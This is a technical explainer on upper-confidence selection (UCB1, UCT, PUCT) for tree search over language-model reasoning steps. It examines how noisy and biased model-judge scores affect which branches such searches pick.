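# Upper-confidence search over language-model outputs when node values are noisy model judgments

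## What is upper-confidence selection, and how does it steer a search over model outputs?

Upper-confidence selection is a rule for dividing a limited number of trials among options whose worth is uncertain. Each option's score is its average result so far plus a bonus that shrinks with each trial of that option. The next trial goes to the option with the highest score. The rule comes from the mathematics of slot machines. Since 2006 it has also been a standard way to choose which part of a search tree to grow next, first in programs that play Go and other board games, and more recently in systems that search over the text a language model might write.

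### Model outputs as a tree

Suppose two numbers, x and y, add up to 10 and multiply to 21, and a language model has to find the sum of their squares by reasoning step by step. It could start by substituting y = 10 − x into xy = 21 and solving the quadratic, by listing pairs that add up to 10 until one multiplies to 21, or by using the identity x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, which quickly gives 100 − 42 = 58. Each first step allows several second steps, some of them wrong (forgetting the 2 in the identity gives 79), and each second step allows several third steps, and so on until a final answer.

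These possibilities form a tree with the problem statement at its root. Each point in the tree, called a node, holds the solution as written so far. A branch is a node together with everything that can grow from it. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes most such systems as deterministic, meaning that adding a given step to a partial solution always produces the same longer partial solution. The randomness comes from the model sampling its continuations. Some systems instead store a complete answer in each node and move to the next node by rewriting that answer.

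The trees are too big to list in full. With only two continuations per step, an eight-step solution has 256 possible endings and a twenty-step one has more than a million. For mathematics and logic, the survey by Wei and colleagues gives typical depths of 8 to 20 and typical budgets of 16 to 128 rollouts, where a rollout is one trial run through the tree.

A node's true value is the chance that it leads to a correct answer, given the model that writes the continuations and the procedure that picks among them. The search can only estimate this value from trials. Suppose the identity opening has a true value of 0.95. If the search samples two completions of it, exactly one will fail about one time in ten, and the branch's average will then be 0.50. A search that always extends the branch with the highest average would drop the identity opening at that point and might never return to it. A search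 that spreads its trials evenly would instead keep spending trials on branches that have already failed many times.

### Bandits and regret

The simplest form of this dilemma is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A player faces K machines. Each pays random rewards with an average that the player does not know, and the player decides after every play which machine to try next. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, measure a strategy by its regret, the expected reward lost by not playing the best machine every time. If machine j falls short of the best machine's average by a gap Δⱼ, and the strategy plays it Tⱼ(n) times in n plays, then

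regret after n plays = sum over all machines of Δⱼ × E[Tⱼ(n)].

Some regret is unavoidable, because finding out which machine is best requires playing the others. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays. A strategy that matches this rate wastes a smaller and smaller fraction of its plays.

Regret counts the loss from every bad choice, which suits a gambler who loses money on each bad play. In a search for an answer, a bad choice only uses computing time and the final answer is what matters, so regret is not quite the right measure for reasoning problems. UCT, the best-known tree version of the upper-confidence rule, remains the common choice, but Domshlak and Feldman argued in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that it is unlikely to be the best one for planning one decision at a time.

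### Where the bonus comes from

The rule that Auer and colleagues analysed, UCB1, begins by playing every machine once. After that it always plays the machine with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / s),

where t is the number of plays so far on all machines and s the number on this one. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, and the name is literal: the total is meant to be a number that the machine's true average almost certainly does not exceed.

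The bonus follows from the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality. If s rewards between 0 and 1 are drawn from a source with mean μ, the probability that their average falls below μ by a or more is at most e^(−2sa²), and the same limit applies to exceeding μ by a or more. Auer and colleagues allow the bound a failure probability of 1/t⁴ after t total plays. Setting e^(−2sa²) equal to 1/t⁴ and solving for a gives the bonus, √(2 ln t / s). After 20 total plays, the chance that a given machine's average is below its true mean by more than the bonus is at most 1 in 160,000.

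Adding the bonus keeps regret low because it limits how often UCB1 plays an inferior machine. UCB1 can prefer an inferior machine to the best one only if the best machine's average is too low by more than its bonus, the inferior machine's average is too high by more than its own bonus, or the inferior machine's bonus is still large enough to cover the gap Δ. The first two are rare and account for only a handful of plays over all time. The third can no longer be true once the inferior machine has had 8 ln n / Δ² plays. The expected number of plays of that machine is therefore at most 8 ln n / Δ² plus about 4.3. Regret grows logarithmically, which is the best possible rate, though the constant is not the best possible.

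The argument rests on the following conditions.

- Rewards lie in a known range, here 0 to 1. The bonus is in the same units as the rewards, so a bonus of 0.5 is large or small only relative to that range.
- Every play brings a fresh draw. Whatever a machine has paid before, its expected next payment is still its mean, and so errors in single rewards cancel out in the average.
- The mean stays put for as long as the player is learning it.
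- The rewards are unbiased: their mean is the very quantity that the player wants to maximise, and not a stand-in for it.

The proof does not require full independence. Auer and colleagues note that rewards from different machines may depend on one another, and that within one machine, the expected next reward given all the earlier ones need only equal that machine's mean. This condition is only mildly weaker than independence, and a machine that returned the same wrong number on every play would still violate it.

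### UCT: a bandit at every node

Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), carried the rule over to trees by treating every node as a bandit of its own, with its children as the machines. They named the method UCT, for UCB applied to trees. It is the best-known form of Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree by repeating a loop of four phases:

1. Selection. Starting from the root, the search applies the upper-confidence rule at each node to pick a child, and continues downwards until it reaches a node that it has not yet extended.
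2. Expansion. It adds one or more children to that node. In a search over text, the language model writes candidate next steps.
3. Evaluation. The new node receives a number. In the original method this is the reward from playing on to the end, for instance by finishing the solution and checking whether it gives 58; many language-model systems put the score of a judge, meaning a model that rates the node, in its place.
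4. Backup. The search adds this number to the running average of every node on the path back to the root, and adds one to each of their visit counts.

Many descriptions call the last two phases "simulation" and "backpropagation". Each pass through the loop is one iteration. When the budget runs out, the search returns the branch with the highest average value or, in some versions, the most visits.

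At each node, selection compares the children by

Q + C·√(ln N / n),

where Q is the child's average, n its visit count and N the visit count of the parent. The number C is the exploration constant, which sets how much the bonus weighs against the average. UCB1 corresponds to C = √2, or about 1.41.

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the search on the sum-of-squares problem has divided its first 20 iterations among the three openings as follows.

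| Opening | Visits n | Average Q | Bonus at C = 1 | Total at C = 1 | Total at C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 12 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Listing pairs | 6 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Identity | 2 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 0.62 |

With C = 1, the next visit goes to the identity, the opening with the worst average, whereas with C = 0.1 it goes to substitution. The switch happens at a C of about 0.28. At C = 1, if the identity's average stays at 0.50, it receives the next three visits before listing pairs overtakes it.

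The constant C also determines whether the total is still a useful confidence bound. Putting C·√(ln N / n) into the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality gives a failure probability of at most N^(−2C²). For N = 20, this limit is 1 in 400 when C = 1. When C = 0.1 it is 94%, so the bound gives no useful assurance and the bonus does little more than break ties. In a short search, the textbook value of C = √2 makes the bonus larger than the entire range of possible rewards for any branch with fewer than 2 ln N visits, about six in this example, so most early decisions depend on the visit counts and hardly at all on the results. C is therefore usually tuned by experiment, but the original proof no longer applies to the tuned value.

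A language model can write the same idea in many ways, and UCT keeps a separate visit count for each wording. This problem doesn't normally arise in board games, because different moves lead to different positions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, show it in a tree from a real run. Two sibling branches make the same substitution in different words and reach the same quadratic, while another sibling uses a product identity. One substitution branch has had eight visits. The other substitution branch and the identity branch have had one each, so UCT gives them the same bonus, even though the search has already tried the substitution many times. The paper also proves, for a simplified bandit, that if every inferior option comes in m equivalent versions, regret approaches m times what it would be with shared counts.

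The proposed remedy replaces the visit count with a learned estimate of how familiar a step is, read from the model's internal representations. In models trained with the new method, making only this change at inference raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.71 for Qwen3-4B. Closeness in learned count correlates only weakly with similarity of content (0.25 to 0.36), so better estimates may bring further gains. The plain visit count n in the formula is a rather crude measure of what a search has tried.

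### PUCT: adding a prior

UCT has to try every child of a node at least once before the formula applies, which is wasteful when most of them are poor. The Go program AlphaGo used a variant that takes prior information into account, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, and its successors made that variant standard. PUCT, in the form that another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives for the later program MuZero, picks the child with the highest

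Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n),

where P is the child's prior probability and N the total number of visits to all the children. In game programs a neural network supplies P. For reasoning, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes it to be the probability that the language model itself assigns to the step. *Branch2Skill* (2026), a recent system that builds trees of reasoning steps, gives siblings equal priors when those probabilities are unavailable.

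The prior can change which option the search selects. With the counts and averages in the table and c = 1, equal priors of one third give totals of 0.81 for substitution, 0.81 for listing pairs and 1.00 for the identity, so the search selects the identity, as it did under UCT. If the model instead assigns priors of 0.6 to substitution, 0.3 to listing pairs and 0.1 to the identity, the totals become 0.91, 0.79 and 0.65, and the search selects substitution.

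Weighting by a prior goes back to Rosin's *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context* (2011), whose PUCB rule gives each machine a weight before play starts. The paper shows that PUCB's worst-case regret after n plays is of order (1/M)·√(n ln n), where M is the weight on the best machine, against √(K n ln n) for UCB1 with K machines. Leaving constants aside, the prior helps when M is greater than 1/√K, which means a weight above 0.1 with 100 machines and above 0.5 with four.

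This result does not carry over to PUCT. Weichart (2025) points out in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that nobody published a complete proof linking PUCT to PUCB, and that its form appears to come from experiment. PUCT's bonus grows with √N, whereas UCB1's grows with √(ln N), and it falls as 1/(1 + n), whereas UCB1's falls as 1/√n. Later work justified PUCT by showing that it approximately solves an optimisation problem that trades off high averages against staying close to the prior.

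PUCT can leave a child unvisited for a very long time. If a program treats an unvisited child's average value as zero and sets c = 1, the search will not choose a step with a prior of 0.01 over a sibling averaging 0.70 until the parent has had about 5,000 visits. A search of 50 iterations would therefore never try that step, so it could not correct the model's low prior.

### What the convergence guarantee covers

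The condition that mean rewards stay fixed fails inside a tree, even when every reward is genuine. A node's average drifts because the rewards it passes up the tree depend on which of its descendants the search chooses, and those choices change as the search collects more rewards. Kocsis and Szepesvári designed their analysis to handle this drift. Their main theorem is that the error in the estimated value at the root shrinks in proportion to (ln n)/n, and that the probability of choosing the wrong action there goes to zero as the number of iterations n grows to infinity.

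Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, traced a gap in the proof to a step that needs a form of independence which rewards inside a tree do not have. They obtained a guarantee by replacing the logarithm in the bonus with a power, which makes the bonus proportional to N^(1/4)/√n, and they observe that the bonus in AlphaGo Zero is closer to this shape than to the original one. Recent theory, such as *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), also uses power-type bonuses. Under the corrected theorem, the error has two parts. One shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, so four times as many iterations halve it. The other is a fraction of the initial error in the values at the bottom of the tree, and further iterations at the same depth do not remove it.

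Both theorems concern the long run, and the long run can be very long. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a tree in which UCT settles on the best branch only after an initial phase whose length grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as the tree gets deeper. At each level the search can stop and collect a reward, and that reward gets smaller the further down it goes; only at the very bottom is there a reward of 1. Everything the search sees on the way argues against continuing. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired the proof and extended it to PUCT. For depth 20, c = 4 and equal priors, their formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ trials, or roughly 10⁷⁷, in a tree with about a million endpoints. (They print an even larger number, apparently from using a natural logarithm where the formula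 has one to base 2.)

Such trees are contrived, and a program that refuses to visit the same ending twice would avoid the problem. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) rightly notes that such worst-case results don't explain why UCT did so well at Go with a limited number of iterations. Kocsis and Szepesvári found that, on random game trees with B moves per position and depth D, the number of iterations UCT needed grew roughly as B^(D/2), so adding two levels to a binary tree about doubled the work. This growth is far slower than in the worst case, but still exponential in depth.

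Language-model searches run on small budgets. Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 rollouts for mathematics, 16 to 64 for writing code, and 20 to 50 for autonomous agents. At these budgets, even the bound for a plain bandit, with no tree and unbiased rewards, is uninformative. If the mean rewards of two options differ by 0.1, the limit of 8 ln n / Δ² on wasted plays exceeds the total number of plays until n reaches about 7,100. UCB1 may well find the better option much sooner, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that in a search of 50 iterations.

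## Where does a node's value come from when a model is the judge?

Ideally, the upper-confidence rule would use the true value V(p) of a partial solution p, which is the chance that a particular generator will complete p correctly. A half-solved quadratic may therefore have a value of 0.9 for a generator that rarely makes algebra mistakes and 0.6 for one that often does.

On a problem with a known answer, a researcher can estimate V(p) by sampling completions and counting the correct ones. If the value is near 0.5, 16 completions give a standard error of 0.125, and 100 give 0.05. Sampling 100 completions for one node would use up most of the budget of even a large search. In real use, nobody knows the answer in advance, so the completions can't be marked. Language-model searches therefore use a judge's score in place of V(p).

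The judge's score often measures something slightly different from the node's value. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the reward for a single step, rated on its own, from the value of a partial solution, meaning its potential to reach a correct answer. On the sum-of-squares problem, a judge that rates correctness will give full marks to the step "x² means x times x", which is correct but brings the solution no nearer.

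The same gap appears when nodes hold complete answers. If the search stops at an answer, that answer's true value is 1 or 0. If the search can still rewrite it, a wrong answer can still have a high value. For example, the answer 79 comes from forgetting the 2 in the identity, and correcting that one mistake gives 58. In *Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions via Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) therefore define a node's value as the expected quality of refining its answer further. But in their scoring prompt, they tell the model to find every flaw and deduct points for it, so the model rates the answer as it stands.

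### Six kinds of score

The score that takes the least computation is the step's log-likelihood, because the model already computes the token probabilities as it writes. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in the step. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used it as one of the rewards in RAP (Reasoning via Planning), an early system of this kind. Log-likelihood measures how likely the model is to write a step, so a common mistake can score well. It also falls with length. At a typical probability of 0.8 per token, a step of 10 tokens scores −2.2 and one of 30 tokens scores −6.7.

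RAP can also ask the model "Is this reasoning step correct?" and take the probability that the next word is "Yes". The model processes the partial solution but doesn't generate any text, so this takes little compute if the system has access to the model's token probabilities. The result lies between 0 and 1 and resembles the probability that the step is correct, but it is strictly only the probability that the next word is "Yes". Repeating the same question gives the same number, apart from small numerical differences.

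A written score works with any model. The judge writes a short assessment that ends with a number, so each judgment takes dozens or hundreds of tokens. Because the model samples its text, a second judgment of the same node may give a different number. Zhang and colleagues found that these scores were too similar to tell answers apart. To fix this, they told the judge to mark harshly and never give full marks, and they subtracted a constant from any score above 95 out of 100.

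Agreement among samples can provide a node's value without an explicit judgment. RAP draws several answers to the same sub-question and uses the share of the most common one as a measure of confidence. This requires several generations per node, so RAP omits it when playing a solution through to the end. Agreement also fails to detect shared mistakes. If eight out of ten samples reach the same wrong answer by omitting a factor of 2, that answer scores 0.8.

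Instead of prompting a general model, developers can train a scorer. A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of a partial solution, while a value model predicts the chance that the partial solution will lead to a correct answer. Developers usually build these scorers by replacing a language model's last layer, which produces words, with a small network that produces one number. Scoring is then quick, but training needs many labelled steps. Human labels are expensive, and developers increasingly use tree search to generate labels instead, according to the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues. A value model trained on one generator's completions learns which partial solutions that generator can complete correctly, so its estimates may not be accurate for another generator.

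The last substitute is the closest to the original Monte Carlo method. The generator completes the solution from the node, and a judge scores the result. Each trial requires a full completion and a judgment, but it gives a fresh sample of where the branch leads. The judge can still make mistakes, and a wrong answer that it scores highly will count as a success each time the generator reaches it.

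### Searching over partial solutions

RAP breaks a mathematics problem into sub-questions. Each action proposes a new sub-question, the same model answers it, and the resulting node holds the intermediate values found so far. The reward for a step is a weighted geometric mean,

r = r₁^α × r₂^(1−α),

where r₁ is the model's own rating of how helpful the sub-question is and r₂ is the agreement among the sampled answers. With α = 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. A very low score on either part drags the product down.

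For the backup, RAP departs from the running average of UCT. The value of a step is the highest average reward along any explored path from that step to an end:

Q = max over explored paths of average(r at this step, ..., r at the last step).

A poor continuation therefore doesn't lower a step's value once the search has found a better continuation. The exploration bonus is the usual one, with a weight w that Hao and colleagues leave as a free parameter.

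Experiments with RAP show that the best score to use as a reward depends heavily on the task. In Blocksworld, where the model plans moves to rearrange stacks of blocks, RAP succeeded in 46% of cases with log-likelihood alone, 14% with self-evaluation alone and 2% with no reward. Log-likelihood combined with a count of the goal conditions already met reached 88%, and adding self-evaluation raised this to 91%. On the first 300 problems of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, adding self-evaluation to answer agreement raised accuracy from 35.0% to 41.0% with one iteration, but only from 44.7% to 45.0% with ten, a difference of one problem. Adding log-likelihood to answer agreement instead lowered the ten-iteration result from 44.7% to 42.3%.

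Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *VReST*, applied the scheme to questions about images. Their reward is the square root of the product of two "Yes" probabilities, one for whether the sub-questions so far are useful and one for whether the latest answer is correct. A node's value is the average reward from that node to the end of the path, and C is 1. Even with only 10 iterations, up to 8 steps per path and 5 candidates per step, the search may require as many as 800 yes-or-no judgments from the model for one problem.

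RAP and VReST work entirely inside the model. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, built LATS for agents that also act, for example by looking up Wikipedia passages or browsing an online shop. Each node holds the task, the actions so far and what the environment returned. Its initial value is

V = λ × (written score) + (1 − λ) × (self-consistency score),

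where the self-consistency score favours actions that the model proposed more than once among its samples, normally five. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for question answering and arithmetic puzzles and to 0.8 for programming and shopping, with an exploration constant of 1. The judge sees the environment's response before it scores the node, which gives it more to go on than the model's own reasoning.

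LATS then continues the run to its end, receives a reward from the environment and adds it to the running average of every node on the path. In the published pseudocode, visit counters start at one, so the judge's score enters the average as one earlier result. It therefore counts heavily early on, but makes up only a tenth of the average after nine completed runs through the node. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, removing the judge's written score cut accuracy from 63% to 37%, because the only signal left was the rare success at the end of a run. The full system used about 173,000 tokens per solved question. *ML-Tool-Bench* (2025), a later test of planning for machine-learning tasks, cautions that LATS's value estimates can be noisy and that inconsistent scoring may limit how far ahead it can plan.

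*SRA-MCTS* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses tree search to produce training data for programming. Each node holds a plan step in plain language. To score a step, the model checks four criteria in order: correctness of the step, coherence, completeness and correctness of the whole solution. It stops at the first criterion that applies and picks a whole number from that criterion's band; if none applies, the step gets the full 10 points. The backup mixes the parent's own score with the average of its children's scores, weighted by visits. C is 0.5, which is small relative to the ten-point scale. The model also decides when the plan is complete, so an overconfident judge can end the search early.

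### Searching over complete answers

MCTSr (Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine), the system of Zhang and colleagues, starts from a complete answer, which may be as empty as "I don't know". To extend a node, the model criticises the answer and rewrites it, and the new version becomes a child. The model then scores the answer from −100 to 100, and does so again on later visits. If R is the list of scores that an answer has received, its own value is

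Q = ½ × (lowest score in R + average of R).

Scores of 80, 60, 90 and 70 have an average of 75 and a minimum of 60, so Q is 67.5. If a fifth score is −20, the average drops to 56 and Q to 18. Zhang and colleagues added the minimum to counter the judge's tendency to give everything similar scores. But the minimum can never rise as judgments accumulate, so a single harsh score keeps lowering the value permanently, and an answer that the model has judged often is more likely to have received one.

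The backup sets a parent's value to the midpoint between its own Q and the best Q among its children. Selection also works differently from ordinary UCT. MCTSr does not walk down from the root, and instead compares all the answers in the tree that still have room for more children. An answer drops out of this pool only when it has reached a set number of children and at least one of them scores higher than it does. Among the candidates, the rule adds a bonus to Q that follows the usual pattern,

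c × √((ln N + 1) / (n + ε)),

where N and n are the visit counts of the parent and the node, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Zhang and colleagues name no particular value for c. On a scale 200 points wide, a value chosen for rewards between 0 and 1 would add next to nothing.

### Rewriting the formula for self-evaluation

These designs mostly keep the form of the UCT rule and change its inputs, whereas *SELT* (Self-Evaluation LLM Tree Search; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the rule itself. SELT completes a solution from the selected node and has the same model score the final answer. For comparison, it groups the answers found so far into at most five clusters by similarity of wording and shows the model the best-scored answer from each. These reference answers change during the search, so the same answer may receive different scores early and late.

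The first change pulls uncertain averages towards the middle. If S is the sum of a node's scores, n its number of visits and m the average score in the whole tree, SELT replaces the average S/n with

(2m + S) / (2 + n).

Suppose the tree's average is 0.6 and a new branch receives a score of 1.0. The branch's value is then 0.73, and ten such scores would bring it to 0.93. This is a sensible precaution against a single lucky judgment, but it doesn't correct for a judge that overrates the branch every time.

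The second change affects the bonus. UCT divides the logarithm of the parent's visits by the node's own visits. SELT uses the node's own visits in both places:

C × √(2 ln n / n), with C usually √2.

Wu and colleagues wanted a gentler bonus that would encourage deeper search, and they argue that it still favours the less-visited of two children. This holds reliably only when both have at least three visits. For a node with one visit, ln n is zero and so is the bonus; with two visits the bonus is 1.18, with three 1.21 and with ten 0.96. SELT also differs from UCT in that a neglected branch's bonus does not grow as its siblings collect visits, so nothing in the bonus brings the search back to a branch that did badly at first. The score with this bonus is no longer an upper confidence bound in the sense of UCB1.

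The experiments give the new formula mixed support. Wu and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B for 100 search steps per question on roughly 100 questions in each of three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When the search worked sentence by sentence, the two changes together raised the accuracy of the best leaf's answer from 39% to 49% in mathematics, from 72% to 77% in physics and from 56% to 63% in chemistry. With whole responses, accuracy rose from 73% to 75% in physics but fell from 47% to 44% in mathematics and from 62% to 58% in chemistry. With so few questions, several of these differences could be due to chance.

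### What a visit counts

In UCB1, n is the number of fresh draws of a machine's reward, and the bonus shrinks as n grows because each draw makes the average more reliable. The systems here use n to count different events.

| System | C | What adds to n | What the search learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | free parameter | a path through the node | stored scores of further steps |
| VReST | 1 | a path through the node | stored scores of further steps |
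| SRA-MCTS | 0.5 | selection of the node | scores of new child steps |
| LATS | 1 | a run through the node | a reward from the end of the run |
| SELT | usually √2 | a completion from the node or below it | a judged final answer |
| MCTSr | free parameter | another judgment of the answer | a new score for the same text |

Suppose a search has visited the identity opening five times. In RAP, the model judged that opening once, when it created the node, and the system stored the score. Later visits can change the node's value only through the scores of steps further down. The bonus still shrinks with each visit, even though the model hasn't judged the opening again. In SELT, five visits produce five completed solutions, and the model judges the ending of each, which is much closer to the conditions the original rule was designed for.

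In MCTSr, n is the number of scores an answer has received. Judging a child also triggers a new judgment of its parent, so parents collect scores faster. Repeated judging lets the search average out differences between judgments, which a stored score doesn't allow, though the minimum in Q partly undoes this averaging.

Readers cannot tell from the formula alone which kind of visit a system uses. *MC-NEST* (Rabby, Keya and Auer, 2024) builds on MCTSr and keeps its backup rule and the general shape of its bonus, but it scores each new answer only once and raises the visit counts of the nodes above it during the backup. An answer with ten visits has ten scores of its own in MCTSr, but in MC-NEST it may have a single score and nine later rewrites somewhere below it.

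### Feedback that a program can check

Some tasks offer a signal that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Unit tests can check a program, and a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. In PG-TD, a code-writing system described in the 2025 survey by Wei and colleagues, an unfinished program gets a reward of 0 and a finished one gets the share of test cases it passes. If those tests capture what the user wants, this is the kind of reward the upper-confidence rule was designed for. Such checks usually need a complete answer, so a search that needs guidance earlier must play the solution out or fall back on a judge.

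A reward that looks like an objective check can still depend on a model's judgment. For programming tasks, LATS uses the percentage of tests passed as its reward, but a language model writes those tests, normally four per problem. The official test suite is used only at the end, to grade the chosen program. If a generated test has the wrong expected output, it will penalise correct programs every time. RAP's Blocksworld reward has a similar weakness. It is calculated by matching the position of the blocks against the goal, but that position is the model's own prediction of what its moves would do.

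In the HotPotQA experiments with LATS, by contrast, the environment reports whether a submitted answer is correct, and the search can continue if it is not. Zhou and colleagues chose this set-up to study how well an agent uses good feedback, and they gave the competing methods the same feedback. The 63% accuracy therefore comes from a search with true rewards at the end of each run and model-judged scores along the way, so it can't show how LATS would perform if a model also had to judge the final answers.

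### Current practice

The systems from 2023 and 2024 established the habit of putting a model's opinion where UCT expects a reward. More recent designs often combine several opinions or train a separate judge. The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues finds many systems with dedicated scorers alongside others that still reuse the generator. ReST-MCTS* applies a value model to the entire partial solution. TS-LLM has a value model for unfinished solutions and a second model for finished ones. AlphaLLM adds three signals with adjustable weights:

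Q = β₁ × (value estimate) + β₂ × (step score) + β₃ × (score of the final outcome).

LLaMA-Berry searches over complete answers. It trains a model to compare two answers at a time and bases each answer's score on its rank among those found so far. A node's score can therefore change when the search finds new answers, even if the node's own answer stays the same.

The survey's recommendations differ by task. For mathematics, it lists process reward models or self-refinement, with averaged or summed backups and a PUCT constant between 1 and 4. For code, where tests give a reliable yes or no, it suggests keeping the maximum value, since one working program is enough. For tasks that require retrieving documents and reasoning from them, it lists the minimum, since a chain of evidence is only as reliable as its least reliable step.

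Judging and search also share a computing budget. Across the studies it covers, the survey reports robust gains when evaluation takes roughly 20–30% of the computation at inference. It approximates each model's computation as proportional to its size times the number of tokens it processes. To stay within that range, a judge as large as the generator can process only about 25 to 43 tokens for every 100 the generator processes. Even counting only the tokens each model writes, such a judge takes half of the computation when its critique is as long as the step it assesses.

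## What do random noise and persistent bias do to the choice of branches?

A judge's scores for a node can be wrong in two ways. They can scatter from one judgment to the next, and they can scatter around the wrong number. If V is the node's true value, each score is

score = V + b + e,

where b is persistent bias, which is the same every time the judge scores that node, and e is random noise, which changes with each judgment and averages zero. The bias can differ between nodes. A judge might overrate one step by 0.20 and score its sibling correctly.

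Averaging k judgments divides the standard deviation of the noise by √k but leaves the bias b unchanged, so the average approaches V + b. Suppose two siblings have true values of 0.60 and 0.50, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. Without bias, one judgment of each ranks the worse sibling higher 24% of the time, and averaging 16 judgments of each cuts this to about 0.2%. If the judge also overrates the worse sibling by 0.20, one judgment of each misranks them 76% of the time, and averaging 16 of each raises this to 99.8%.

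When RAP judges a step once and stores the score, later visits don't average out the noise in that judgment. The noise stays in the score for the rest of the search and acts exactly like bias. In the unbiased example, the risk of misranking stays at 24% however often the search visits the two nodes. Only a new search, with new judgments, would draw the noise again. The probability of the word "Yes" has hardly any noise, so nearly all of its error is bias.

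### How much judges disagree with themselves

The scatter can be large. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judge models three times each on identical prompts. One task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source article, and another was to choose the better of two conversations. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.8. The accuracy figures in the table compare the summary judgments with human labels and give both labels equal weight.

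| Judge | Self-agreement, summaries | Self-agreement, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. A majority vote raised every judge's accuracy, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, but Qwen3 still got about a fifth of the summaries wrong. Not all of those remaining errors are bias, because three votes don't remove all the noise and some of the human labels may be mistaken. Turning off sampling makes a judge perfectly consistent, but it slightly lowered accuracy for all three judges, and repeated runs can no longer reveal the errors that remain.

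Consistency is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. On a third task, rating summaries from 1 to 5, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the judges generally agreed with themselves more than human raters agreed with one another. But the judges' agreement with human experts was at most 0.73, for factual consistency, and sometimes fell below zero for fluency. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges score every response three times from 0 to 100, and the analysis measures the stability of the scores separately from their agreement with people. Judging a summary is partly a matter of taste, so the figures may well be better for checking a step of algebra. Newer models may also be more consistent than these three.

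### Where a trained scorer's bias comes from

A process reward model normally returns the same number each time it reads the same text. Practically all of its error is persistent. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split that error in two:

score − V₂ = (score − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂).

V₁ is the probability that the generator used to make the training labels completes the solution correctly, and V₂ is the same probability for the generator used in the search. The first bracket is the scorer's error in learning what its labels were meant to represent. The second bracket would remain even with perfect training.

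Qiao and colleagues isolated the first part by training a scorer on questions about images and testing it with the generator held fixed. On new problems from a familiar collection, its errors centred on zero but varied from one partial solution to another. The errors were substantially larger on a geometry collection kept out of training. For the second part, they switched to a weaker generator, sampled 16 completions of each partial solution and compared the success rate with the score. The scores were now too high on average, and the overestimate was greater on the less familiar problems. Another language model marked the completions, so the measured success rates also contain some error.

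Errors that average zero across many problems can still harm a search. The search compares only a few siblings, each with its own persistent error, and underrating a step on one problem does not offset overrating a step on another. A generator mismatch can also change the order of siblings. Suppose a strong generator completes the substitution opening correctly 96% of the time and the identity opening 94% of the time, while a weak one, which often makes mistakes in long algebra, manages 60% and 85%. A scorer that had learned the strong generator's chances perfectly would favour the substitution opening, which is the worse choice for the weak generator.

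### UCB finds the highest score, not the highest value

The theorem of Auer and colleagues still applies to a biased judge, as long as the noise is fresh in each judgment and the scores stay between 0 and 1. However, the judge's scores for a node average V + b rather than the true value V, so the "best" branch in the theorem is the one with the highest V + b, and the gap Δ in the bound is a gap in V + b. Over the first n visits, each other branch receives a number of visits that grows only with ln n, and the branch with the highest V + b receives the rest.

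If that branch is also the best in true value, nothing is lost in the long run. Suppose instead that branch A is truly better than branch B, but the judge favours B by more than the difference:

b(B) − b(A) > V(A) − V(B).

B then receives all but a logarithmic number of visits. Each visit to B yields V(A) − V(B) less true value than a visit to A, so regret measured against the true values grows in proportion to n. With an unbiased judge, regret would stay within a multiple of ln n.

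The guarantee for trees also holds for biased scores. Kocsis and Szepesvári require the average rewards at a node to converge, and the averages of biased scores converge to V + b. In the long run the search therefore settles on the action with the highest mean score, which is the wrong one when bias has reversed the order. Kocsis and Szepesvári also prove that UCB never stops exploring and that each option receives at least some constant times ln n trials. These later trials of A don't correct the error, because they only measure its biased mean more precisely.

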